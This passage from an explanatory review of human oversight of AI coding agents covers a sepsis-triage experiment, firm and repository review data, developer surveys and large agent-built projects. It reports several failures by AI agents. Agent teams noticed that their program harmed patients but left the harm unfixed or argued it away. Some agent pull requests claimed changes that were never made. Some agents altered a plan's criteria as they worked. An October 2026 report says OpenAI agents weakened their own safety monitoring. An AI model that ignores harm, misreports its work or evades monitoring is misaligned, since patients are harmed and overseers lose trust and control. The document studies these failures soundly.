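In one programming task, the coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget allowed only 14 treatments for the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. In the other task, they built a program to recommend 50 news articles, and the most popular articles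 were mostly misinformation.

Teams usually sacrificed safety more than single coding agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. On the news task, the same model had the smallest gap of all, 3 points. So a good result from a single agent is weak evidence of how a team will behave, as is a good result on a different task.

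Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group leave a problem to someone else. To measure it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the record of each run and note whether any coding agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any tried to fix it. If an agent noticed the harm but didn't act, Sonnet also noted whether it passed the problem to another member of the group or argued that nothing needed fixing. Sonnet had to support each label with a quotation.

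Teams with Mythos Preview tested the whole program less often than single coding agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix what they noticed. Across all five models, single coding agents outscored teams by 24 points on the sepsis task, but by only 4 points among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing.

This is good but not conclusive evidence for the explanation, because the researchers randomly assigned the ways of organising the work but could only observe how the coding agents then behaved. Sonnet also had information about how each run had turned out, which may have biased its labels. On the news task, the same three behaviours accounted for only about a sixth of the gap, and even that could be due to chance.

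The researchers then tried several remedies. The table shows how much each one improved on an ordinary team, averaged across the models, in the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single coding agent | 24 points | 12 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 4 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 2 points |
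| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 5 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 9 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could edit any file. The project manager wrote the document before dividing up the work, and it stated what a safe program had to do. The document seems to have made each programmer more cautious, but it hardly affected how often teams tested the program or noticed harm. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy. On the news task, the lead alone made little difference.

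Mutual critique did not reliably close the gap, whether the programmers reviewed one another, the manager reviewed everyone, or each programmer had its own reviewer. One likely reason is that a reviewer saw one piece of work at a time, and the harm appeared only when the pieces ran together. But reviewers told to consider the whole system did no better on the sepsis task. Reviewers could approve a piece or ask for changes to it, while the lead could fix a problem wherever it arose. Telling all eight programmers that they were responsible and could fix anything also failed, so permission to edit was not enough without a single owner. This explanation of why critique failed is an inference, because the analysis of testing, noticing and fixing left out the teams with reviewers.

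The villagers in Olken's experiment left shared problems to each other out of self-interest. The coding agents seem to have kept to their own parts because they follow instructions closely, which is usually what an engineer wants. This makes the problem easier to correct than self-interest, because the engineer can change the instructions.

In these tasks, the remedy leads to a program that treats more patients but costs more, and a company might prefer a different balance. A lead with permission to edit every file can also do more damage than a programmer confined to one. But an engineer with little time for review would then know to check the lead's tests of the whole program before the eight separate pieces.

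## Records from companies and code repositories

Unlike short experiments, company records cover years of ordinary work and can show how human review changes as coding agents open more pull requests. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that an overloaded reviewer will check each pull request less. Some records fit this prediction closely, while others seem to contradict it.

### Firms before and after they adopted coding agents

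The largest study so far is by Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records combine code changes, calendar events, AI tool use and issues in the tracking program Jira. An issue counts as resolved once the code is in use.

Firms adopted coding agents at different times. Chen and Stratton use a method called staggered difference-in-differences, which compares the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. Suppose a firm opens 30% more pull requests after it adopts coding agents, while firms without them open 8% more. The estimated effect is then 22 percentage points, because the firm would probably have opened 8% more without the agents.

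The method assumes that, without coding agents, adopters would have followed the same path as the other firms. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because how long a firm takes to buy a tool depends on security checks, legal approval and small trials, which have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. The assumption would fail if firms tended to adopt coding agents just as they began a large project.

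In the August 2026 version of the paper, older AI assistants that suggested code had little effect, while coding agents had a much larger effect. The estimates grew in a November version that used newer data. Woodruff (2026) summarises the November results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| After a firm adopts coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
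| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |

The August version ruled out a rise in resolved issues of more than 12%, and the November estimate is just above that limit. Models improved during the five extra months and firms had more practice with them, but the set of firms also changed, so the reason for the increase is unclear. In both versions, finished work grows much less than code. In the November version, firms open about 19% more pull requests for each issue they resolve. Chen and Stratton also checked whether larger issues were hiding a rise in output. They estimated how long each issue would take an engineer and found no sign that issues had grown.

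Much of the extra code is held up in review. Pull requests wait 59.9% longer for a reviewer, reviews take 58.5% longer, and each change receives 38.6% more comments. In the August version, a larger share of changes also needed revisions. If 35.7% more pull requests arrive and each takes 56.1% longer to be approved, about twice as many are open at any moment.

Firms responded by moving engineers' time from writing code to reviewing it. Coding labour fell by an estimated 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. Woodruff had recently written that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it with little scrutiny. After reading the study, Woodruff withdrew the claim and concluded that the typical firm reviews more rigorously than before.

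The labour estimates suggest a smaller change. If review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, reviewers spent about 6% more time on each pull request and about the same time as before on each line of code. The 58.5% increase in review duration probably includes time the reviewer spends waiting for the author or doing something else. As in the queue model, changes can wait much longer when reviewers have less spare time, even if each review takes about as much work as before. These firms seem to have kept up their level of checking, while the overload model predicts less checking when reviewers have a fixed amount of time.

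Firms can't easily buy more of this capacity. In the November data, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff compares this with 17.2% for reviewers picked at random, but the two figures sum to exactly 100%, so the second may be the share of reviews by people who didn't know the code. Either way, a new employee can't immediately replace most of these reviewers. Engineers have usually learned code by writing it, and they now spend less time writing it, so firms may be using up knowledge they are no longer replacing, as the experiment with students who built a web page would suggest.

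Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If review stays at its present speed, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Woodruff worries that managers who see the second figure will demand faster approvals. A team can speed up approval by making smaller changes and writing better tests, or by letting more changes through unread, and the average approval time falls either way.

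### Why much more code leads to few more releases

Demirer and colleagues followed individual developers instead of firms. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier and had been about as active in the preceding weeks. The year's gap matters because many apparent non-adopters may use AI privately, and matching on activity helps account for people often trying a new tool when they are already busy. The researchers tested the method on a paid GitHub subscription without AI features and found no lasting effect.

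The table shows the rise in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive coding agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous coding agents | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | Not measured |

Adding up the columns gives the paper's main result, a 180% rise in commits but only a 30% rise in releases. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the commit figure includes autonomous coding agents and the release figure doesn't. Without them, commits still rise by about 145%.

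Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, extra code is useless without more human effort, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without more wheels. The model fits the data best at an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to that case.

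In the fitted model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor of *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of:

1/∛(0.25 + 0.75/*A*³)

Twice as much code therefore raises the next stage's output by 43%. Ten times as much raises it by 59%, and so would unlimited code, because by then human effort is the only limit. With an elasticity of 1, ten times as much code would raise the next stage's output more than fivefold. The losses compound over the five stages between a line of code and a release, so even unlimited code raises the number of releases by only about 9%.

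Interactive coding agents have already raised releases by 20%, more than twice that limit. Demirer and colleagues fitted the elasticity to autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines, whereas coding agents also help at later stages. The limit should therefore rise as AI takes over more stages. The estimate also covers all human effort between code and release, including testing and deciding what to publish. For both reasons, it doesn't measure how far AI can replace human review.

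Faster review might still not give people more software they want. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the extra apps are poor or people have trouble finding them. Either way, the 341.4% rise in Chen and Stratton's simulation could overstate the benefit of faster review.

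### A company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per engineer roughly doubled, and by the end of that period the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

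The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
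| Automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled, so roughly nine times as many went without human review. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

The share of pull requests with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. That is close to the 19.5% implied by Aghion and Tirole's overload model, in which doubling the number of proposals halves the attention each one gets if nothing else changes. The match may be partly luck, since someone can read a change carefully and have nothing to add. Reviewers may also have written fewer comments because an AI reviewer had already raised the same points.

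He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The number of reversals also rose even as their share fell. By April 2026, the estimated number of reversals per developer had grown 1.4 times and the number of pull requests 1.8 times.

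He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Since the target was set, those with the AI label received about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. Reviewers therefore gave AI-authored changes slightly more attention than other changes, even as attention to the average change fell. Studies that compare AI-written and human-written code in the same period can easily miss this decline. For example, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. That figure doesn't show whether reviewers checked more or less than they used to.

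### Public repositories with little recorded review

Much research on coding agents in public projects uses *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents on GitHub. The dataset includes the reviews of 33,596 of these pull requests, which come from 2,807 of the more popular repositories.

The AIDev data end on 1 August 2025, according to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), so they are old by the standards of late 2026. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex opened about two thirds of the pull requests in the smaller set, while Claude Code opened only 459. AIDev identifies a coding agent's work by traces such as a special account name or a label, so it misses changes that people made with a coding agent and submitted as their own.

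Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the reviews. Of the 33,596 pull requests, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from AI, and 15.9% had a comment from a person. This might suggest that people neglect coding agents' work in particular. But in repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare them with human-written pull requests, the two received human comments about equally often:

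| Pull requests in the same repositories | By coding agents | By people |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human comment | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the remaining repositories, about 10% of coding agents' pull requests had a human comment. Differences between projects therefore explain much of the low overall rate. Many of the projects may have a single developer who runs the agent and merges the result, with no colleague to comment on it.

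About a quarter of people's comments on coding agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% of their comments on human-written ones. People wrote 0.43 comments per pull request for coding agents and 0.74 for human authors, excluding these instructions and other commands to automated tools. The remaining comments include short remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), and Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

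The count also leaves out approvals without a comment. At the company that doubled its output, about half of all pull requests received only such an approval, and Duma and colleagues' method would have recorded no human involvement in them. People could therefore have read much more than 15.9% of coding agents' public pull requests before merging. Even when someone did comment, they may not have understood the change.

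Earlier studies that He and colleagues cite found that projects accept coding agents' pull requests less often than people's, but merge them faster. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1.7% of coding agents' pull requests had descriptions that badly mismatched the code, for example by claiming changes the agent never made. These pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge, so at least some reviewers probably checked the description against the code instead of trusting it.

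### Why checking fell in one company and held up in others

The firms Chen and Stratton studied avoided the predicted fall in checking partly by spending more time on review. They don't seem to have hired many people to do it, since the August version of the paper found almost no effect on total employment. Aghion and Tirole's model takes as given what the principal gives up to make an effort, but coding agents probably reduce what a company gives up for review. An hour of review used to mean an hour less of writing code, and that loss matters less when agents do much of the writing. An overloaded reviewer will check each change less if her time is fixed, but her employer can give her more time.

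Worse drafts would also lead to more checking. In the earlier numerical example, if congruence falls from 0.9 to 0.85, her chance of becoming informed about a single proposal rises from 19% to 23.5%. If she also receives 35.7% more proposals, that chance falls to about 17%, so a small drop in quality offsets most of the effect of the extra proposals.

The August version's finding that more changes needed revisions supports this explanation. So do records from the testing company CircleCI, where only 70.8% of builds succeeded, a five-year low, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. But He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests went through no more rounds of review than others by the same author, which would be surprising if they were much worse. Size probably matters too, since the company's median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and a longer change takes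 more time to review even if it is just as good.

Approval rules affect where the overload appears. If a repository blocks every merge until a colleague approves, extra pull requests form a queue and approval times rise. The developer of a small public project can usually merge a coding agent's work alone, so extra changes may be merged with no recorded review. Near the end of the period in He and colleagues' study, the company began routing some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which moved it closer to the second case. Even when a rule requires human approval, people can approve changes without reading them.

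A team's average review time can rise even as more of its code is merged without review. Osmani cites figures from the software analytics vendor Faros in which the median review took more than five times as long as before, while merges with no review rose by 31.3%. When reviewers fall behind, some changes wait for them while others are merged without review.

The results also depend on the kind of company studied. Woodruff suggests that firms that pay for detailed records of their engineering are probably more disciplined than most. Chen and Stratton's method accounts for lasting differences between firms, but their result still describes only the firms in their data. The company that doubled its output had publicly made merged pull requests its measure of success. That target did not include careful review, so Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict that engineers neglected it. However,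 the study by He and colleagues covered only one company, so it can't show that the target caused the decline in commented reviews.

The evidence on quality is the hardest to interpret. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. If developers produced 44% more code with the same number of bug reports, reports per line fell by about 30%. Woodruff sees this as a sign that reviewers are catching the bad changes, but coding agents may also have made fewer serious mistakes, or some bugs may not have been found yet. The study has no data on outages, but an engineer at one firm told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated code had caused outages there, after which the firm required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

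Faros does count serious failures, and its figures are much worse. Osmani reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. In an earlier Faros study, cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and had 9% more bugs. Osmani warns that Faros sells to companies with this problem, and teams that adopt AI fastest may differ from others. Bug reports, reversals and outages also measure different things. One faulty change to a payment system can stop a shop from trading but add only one bug report and one reversal to its records.

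These records don't directly show whether review was meaningful, because nobody knows which of the approved and rejected changes were bad. A company could learn more by tracing each outage to the pull request that caused it and noting whether a person had commented on the change, approved it without comment or never opened it. The company would have to compare changes of similar risk, since reviewers probably comment most on the changes that worry them.

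## Surveys, interviews and project reports

A company's records show that a reviewer approved a pull request, but not whether the reviewer read the code, tried out the program or only glanced at the test results. Researchers have tried to find out by watching developers at work and asking them what they do, and some teams have published accounts of their own projects. Most of the developers in these studies and accounts have more code than they can read, so they put much of their effort into something other than reading it.

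### From autopilots to coding agents

Engineers met a similar problem decades ago with aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. Thomas Sheridan's model of human supervisory control has five stages. The supervisor plans by choosing a goal and an approach, teaches by turning the plan into commands, and monitors the machine as it runs. If something goes wrong, she intervenes by revising the commands or taking over. Afterwards she learns from what happened and applies the lessons to the next plan.

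*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) adapts this model to coding agents. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers each spend about 40 minutes on a task from their own project, using their usual coding agent and thinking aloud. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervise agents. The researchers used the diagrams and recordings to derive seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets.

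| Sheridan's stage | Stages with a coding agent | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan | The developer often refines the plan with AI before any work starts |
| Teach | Plan, teach | The plan is also the first instruction, and later teaching consists of follow-up prompts |
| Monitor | Monitor, wait, review | The developer may look away during the work, and judges the finished result separately |
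| Intervene | Teach, manual fix | After a review, the developer prompts again or edits the code by hand |
| Learn | Update assets | The developer writes lessons into files that the coding agent reads next time |

Developers can supervise several coding agents at once because they would otherwise be waiting while each agent works. One participant used the time to plan the next task, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Review became a separate stage partly because coding agents guess. One developer explained that a plan can't capture everything they want, so the agent fills the gaps with guesses that become visible only in the finished work.

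The economic models described earlier leave out most of this work on plans and instructions, even though planning alone can sharply reduce how many coding agents one person can supervise.

The participants had seen Sheridan's five stages before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced how they divided their work. A 40-minute task also can't show how people supervise a project that lasts months.

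### Moving the effort elsewhere

Park and colleagues then looked for the same stages in 102 Reddit discussion threads, with 12,912 comments, posted between May and August 2026. They used an AI model to help find the threads with the most discussion of supervision, so the sample shows what some developers do but not how many do it. In the first 30 threads they coded, a third of the relevant passages were about review, about a fifth were about updating files, and slightly fewer were about planning.

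Some developers put most of their effort into the plan. They limit the coding agent's choices in advance, as in Holmström's delegation problem, by stating what it must not do and which files it may edit. Some have the agent interview them about missing details, or have two models criticise a plan until both agree on it. Others divide the work into small pieces and decide beforehand what will count as finished, such as a particular test passing with no changes outside one file.

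One developer wrote that good plans let coding agents run for days without interruption. Nobody checked this claim, and other developers in the threads had worse experiences. Some of their agents changed the plan's criteria as they worked, or built on their own earlier assumptions until they had drifted far from the task.

Another strategy is to have other AI agents do the checking. These developers sometimes run separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a reviewer that must cover everything tends to give generic advice. Some use models from different companies, though the experiments described earlier suggest that this removes fewer shared blind spots than one might hope.

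Developers also use hooks, small programs that run automatically at a fixed point, such as after every edit. A coding agent may not follow a written rule once its context contains a lot of other text, but a hook always runs. One developer built a relay that passes messages between Claude and Codex, and stops and alerts the developer if anything odd happens. This form of review by exception doesn't rely on a coding agent to report its own problems, but the relay has to be able to detect them.

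The remaining strategy is to turn repeated guidance into reusable files and tools. One developer has coding agents record each mistake in a file for later sessions, and another built a linter after getting tired of writing the same review comments. Suppose a reviewer writes the same comment on 12 pull requests a day and spends two minutes on each. A linter that takes two hours to build would save her that much time in five days, and it would also check the pull requests she never opens.

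Some developers deliberately do some of the work themselves. One periodically rewrites a risky function or a database change without AI, to remember how the system fits together. This may slow the loss of understanding that Balepur and colleagues measured among students, but it uses time the coding agent was supposed to save. Park and colleagues did not measure whether any of these strategies leads to better software.

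### Approving what a coding agent does

A coding agent may stop partway through a task to ask for permission to run a command or read a file. The developer then has to predict the effect of the action, often while she is busy with another task. This differs from code review, where the work is finished and she can reread the diff, ask for changes or refuse to merge.

A coding agent's actions may also have effects that never appear in the diff. In the online shop example, the agent could write faultless code for downloading past orders but delete customer records or send a password to an outside service along the way, and closing the pull request would undo neither. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents had taken routine instructions as wider permission than intended and weakened the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*,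 2026).

*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they reviewed their coding agents' code and approved the agents' actions. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. With about 100 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance, but the true difference could also be larger.

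In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal checks more when more is at stake. The survey only partly supports this. The share of developers who often approved requests without close review was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, compared with 36% for using the internet or outside tools. But developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure people or disrupt operations, approved six of the seven types of request without close review more often than other developers did.

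Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more closely either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving coding agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and for how long each person had used coding agents.

How much freedom developers gave their coding agents depended more on the developer than on the work. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2%. Most of the rest had no clear explanation. Two engineers on one team may therefore give the same agent very different permissions for the same job. The survey report recommends that teams agree on permissions.

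Approving an action without close review can be sensible if the action is familiar or if a sandbox limits the damage. Each approval request also holds up the work until somebody answers it, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, urgency is one of the conditions under which the principal approves without reading. Reading a log afterwards would avoid the delay, but only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their coding agents' actions.

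The researchers also asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy. In 66% of the 175 answers, developers asked for more reliable work. About a third wanted to see what the coding agent was doing and why, a similar share wanted firmer limits on what it could do, and 19% wanted to be able to undo its mistakes. The last two requests correspond to restricting a subordinate's choices and to letting a subordinate act while keeping the right to reverse the result.

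These are all self-reports, and people often misjudge their own work. In an experiment cited in the survey, experienced developers believed that AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer. A developer who skims a diff may likewise believe that she reviewed it carefully. Half of the respondents admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. People have little reason to invent such an admission, so the true share may be higher.

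The researchers had difficulty finding genuine respondents. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, incomplete answers and many completed suspiciously fast. One rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that the respondent had pasted it from an AI chatbot.

### How engineers describe their own reviews

Engineers and their managers also report that review is delaying their work. Kerner describes a survey of 377 people in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders. The AI review vendor CodeRabbit sponsored the survey.

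| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |
| Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging | 82% |
| Coding agents review the code they wrote | 47% |
| Very confident of understanding AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's wider effects | 18% |
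| The organisation tracks defects that reach users | 22% |

The second and third answers can both be true, because many teams have AI review a change before a person does. More importantly, 82% say that people still review the code, but only 26% are very confident that they understand it. 58% said that they grasped the intent of such changes but not every detail, and 11% said that they mostly checked whether the code ran and passed its tests. A reviewer who understands only the intent can reject an unnecessary change but will miss many bugs.

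The 82% may also be too high, because a respondent could easily count a quick approval as a manual review. At the company that doubled its pull requests, only 68% of them had any human review by the end, though the two figures come from different companies and measure different things.

In addition, 68% of respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Without this knowledge, a team that reviews by exception, saving its reviewers' time for risky changes, may spend that time on the wrong ones.

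Respondents also disagreed about who is responsible when one coding agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent chose the person who requested the change, and 14% chose the person who approved it. Osmani's rule that whoever merges a change owns it is therefore far from universally accepted. An engineer who expects the requester to take the blame has less reason to read a change carefully, and the requester may assume that the reviewer has read it.

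CodeRabbit's review rule gives its engineers a reason to be careful. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review, and that the company records the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer releases risky changes without asking for a review, a person has to review all of that engineer's changes until their record improves. The penalty applies to the engineer, who can be deterred, rather than to the coding agents.

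### Supervising code she could not read

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a healthcare platform whose operator was not a programmer and could not read its code. The study draws on two interviews with her and six months of project records. Coding agents wrote software for scheduling, payroll and note-taking, and for less visible jobs such as backups and access control.

She described each feature she wanted and approved or revised the proposed approach. A coding agent wrote the code, and once it passed the project's tests, a separate AI reviewer examined it without seeing the earlier conversation. She then tried the feature in a private copy of the system and decided whether to release it. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies and compared their answers.

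After delegating implementation and most of the review, she kept control through a few decisions with lasting effects, including what went into production and which lessons entered the rulebook that the coding agents read at the start of each session. The system's design also prevented the coding agents from accessing patients' real data. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she had real authority over anything she could see and try for herself, such as a scheduling page. For the rest, she depended on reports from other software.

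That software often misled her. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running, and nobody received a warning. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks never run and 76 of the other 80 pass, such a report shows a pass rate of 95%, although only 76 of the 100 checks are known to have passed.

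In the most serious incident, a monitor with the power to act mistook a long-running job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform. A monitor that could only raise an alarm would have wasted some of the operator's time but wouldn't have interrupted the service. For the same reason, a team may want to have an AI reviewer only comment on code for a while before letting it change anything.

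The operator learned to test a new check by having the coding agents deliberately recreate the failure it was meant to catch. This doesn't require her to read code, and it gives her evidence that the check can detect at least one real fault, which a pass alone would not. In a later comparison with four outside sources of security guidance, the study found that her checks covered 69 of 84 items.

That comparison doesn't show that the platform was secure, because a check can cover the right subject and still work badly. The study also covers only one person and one system, with no comparison project. Its evidence about failures is stronger than its evidence about success, since one misleading monitor is enough to prove that such failures can happen.

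### Large projects that people mostly did not read

Some professional teams have also stopped reading most of their code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, used Codex to produce about a million lines and 1,500 merged pull requests in five months. Three people each reading 200 lines an hour for six hours a day would need more than a year to read that much code.

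Human review was optional on this team, and coding agents did nearly all the reviewing. The engineers spent their time on the environment the agents worked in. They let Codex run the product and inspect its screens and logs so it could reproduce bugs and confirm repairs. Custom linters enforced a strict structure, and their error messages included instructions for the coding agent on how to correct each violation.

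Some of the team's methods failed at first. One large file of instructions took up too much of the model's attention and soon went out of date, so the engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents. Codex also copied poor patterns already in the code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their standards down as rules and had coding agents regularly check for violations. A person can review most of the resulting corrections in under a minute.

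The team also removed most of the checks that can block a merge, because mistakes were easy to fix and waiting slowed the work. The product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, who could probably tolerate an occasional fault. The same policy would be reckless for a payment system. Lopopolo also says the team doesn't yet know how well the design will remain coherent over several years.

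*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an even faster project. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days and added more than a million lines. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and a person reading 200 lines an hour would need six and a half hours to read each minute's output.

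Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files. In the full run, the coding agents almost immediately began undoing one another's work, because they shared a copy of the files and used commands that affected all of it. Sumner banned those commands. Two AI reviewers checked every change; they saw only the diff and initially assumed it was wrong. If a mistake kept happening, Sumner corrected the instructions that had produced it instead of fixing the code.

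The project had an unusually good way to judge the result, because Bun's tests don't depend on the language in which Bun is written and contain about a million assertions, each of which checks one expected result. Anthropic, which owns Bun and employs Sumner, reports in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that all the existing tests passed before the merge, 19 faults appeared afterwards, and the AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside the released version of Claude Code, which supports Anthropic's statement that the new Bun is in use.

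Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, objects to relying on these tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) points out that the same tests failed to catch many bugs in the old version, so passing them doesn't show that a million unreviewed lines are correct. The 19 later faults show that some errors did get through. However, Rust's compiler is another safeguard. It rejects several kinds of memory error that caused many of Bun's earlier bugs, except in the roughly 4% of the code where programmers have relaxed those rules. Kelley's objection still holds for changes in what the program does, because the compiler can't check whether it behaves as users expect.

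Anthropic advises other teams to check their tests by running them on the original program, where they should pass, and then on a deliberately broken one, where they should fail. The healthcare operator had come to test her checks in much the same way. Most new features, however, have no earlier version to compare them with. The engineer at the online shop, for example, could not have used an existing program to find out whether customers wanted refunds in their spreadsheet.

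Other teams have gone further in some respects. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out rules at the company StrongDM that forbid people to write or review code. Coding agents there work from specifications and test scenarios. An article from the open-source organisation AAIF reports that the company A Place for Mom merged 2,822 of 3,478 pull requests in ten months after a ten-stage AI review. One of its engineers, Austin Brown, calls the remaining problem comprehension debt, meaning that someone can release in two hours what used to take two days but may not understand it well enough to repair it in the middle of the night.

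These accounts show that a small team can produce working software on this scale without reading most of it, but not how often such attempts succeed, because teams rarely publish their failures. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell the coding agents they describe, and the AAIF article promotes a conference. Nobody built the same products with careful human review for comparison, so Lopopolo's estimate that the work took a tenth of the usual time is a judgment. The accounts also don't show which of the many safeguards mattered.

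### Limiting incoming work

Lopopolo's team dealt with its shortage of attention by letting changes through quickly. In *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher instead argues for accepting fewer changes. He compares many software projects to a café with too many mobile orders, where nobody knows how long the queue is and customers can't easily cancel. The open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. After a while, many pull requests are too out of date to merge, and their contributors may have lost interest.

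A larger queue doesn't help if work keeps arriving faster than people can review it. Pi, another open-source project, automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust, and sometimes temporarily stops accepting any contributions. In the earlier queue example, cutting arrivals by a quarter was enough to turn an endless backlog into a short wait.

Limiting submissions need not reduce useful output, since in Demirer and colleagues' model, anything beyond review capacity adds nothing. But it matters which submissions are refused. Suppose a reviewer has time for 20 pull requests, and 90% of those from trusted contributors are good, compared with 50% of those from others. If both groups send the same number, she will see about 14 good changes if she picks at random and 18 if she takes only those from trusted contributors. However, a project that always favors trusted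 contributors will struggle to find new ones.

A company can apply the same idea by limiting how many unreviewed pull requests each engineer may have open. An engineer who reaches the limit can leave her coding agents idle or have them improve the changes already awaiting review. The limit would be hard to keep at a company that has told its engineers to double their merged pull requests. It also has little value for a team like Lopopolo's as long as the team's mistakes remain easy to correct.

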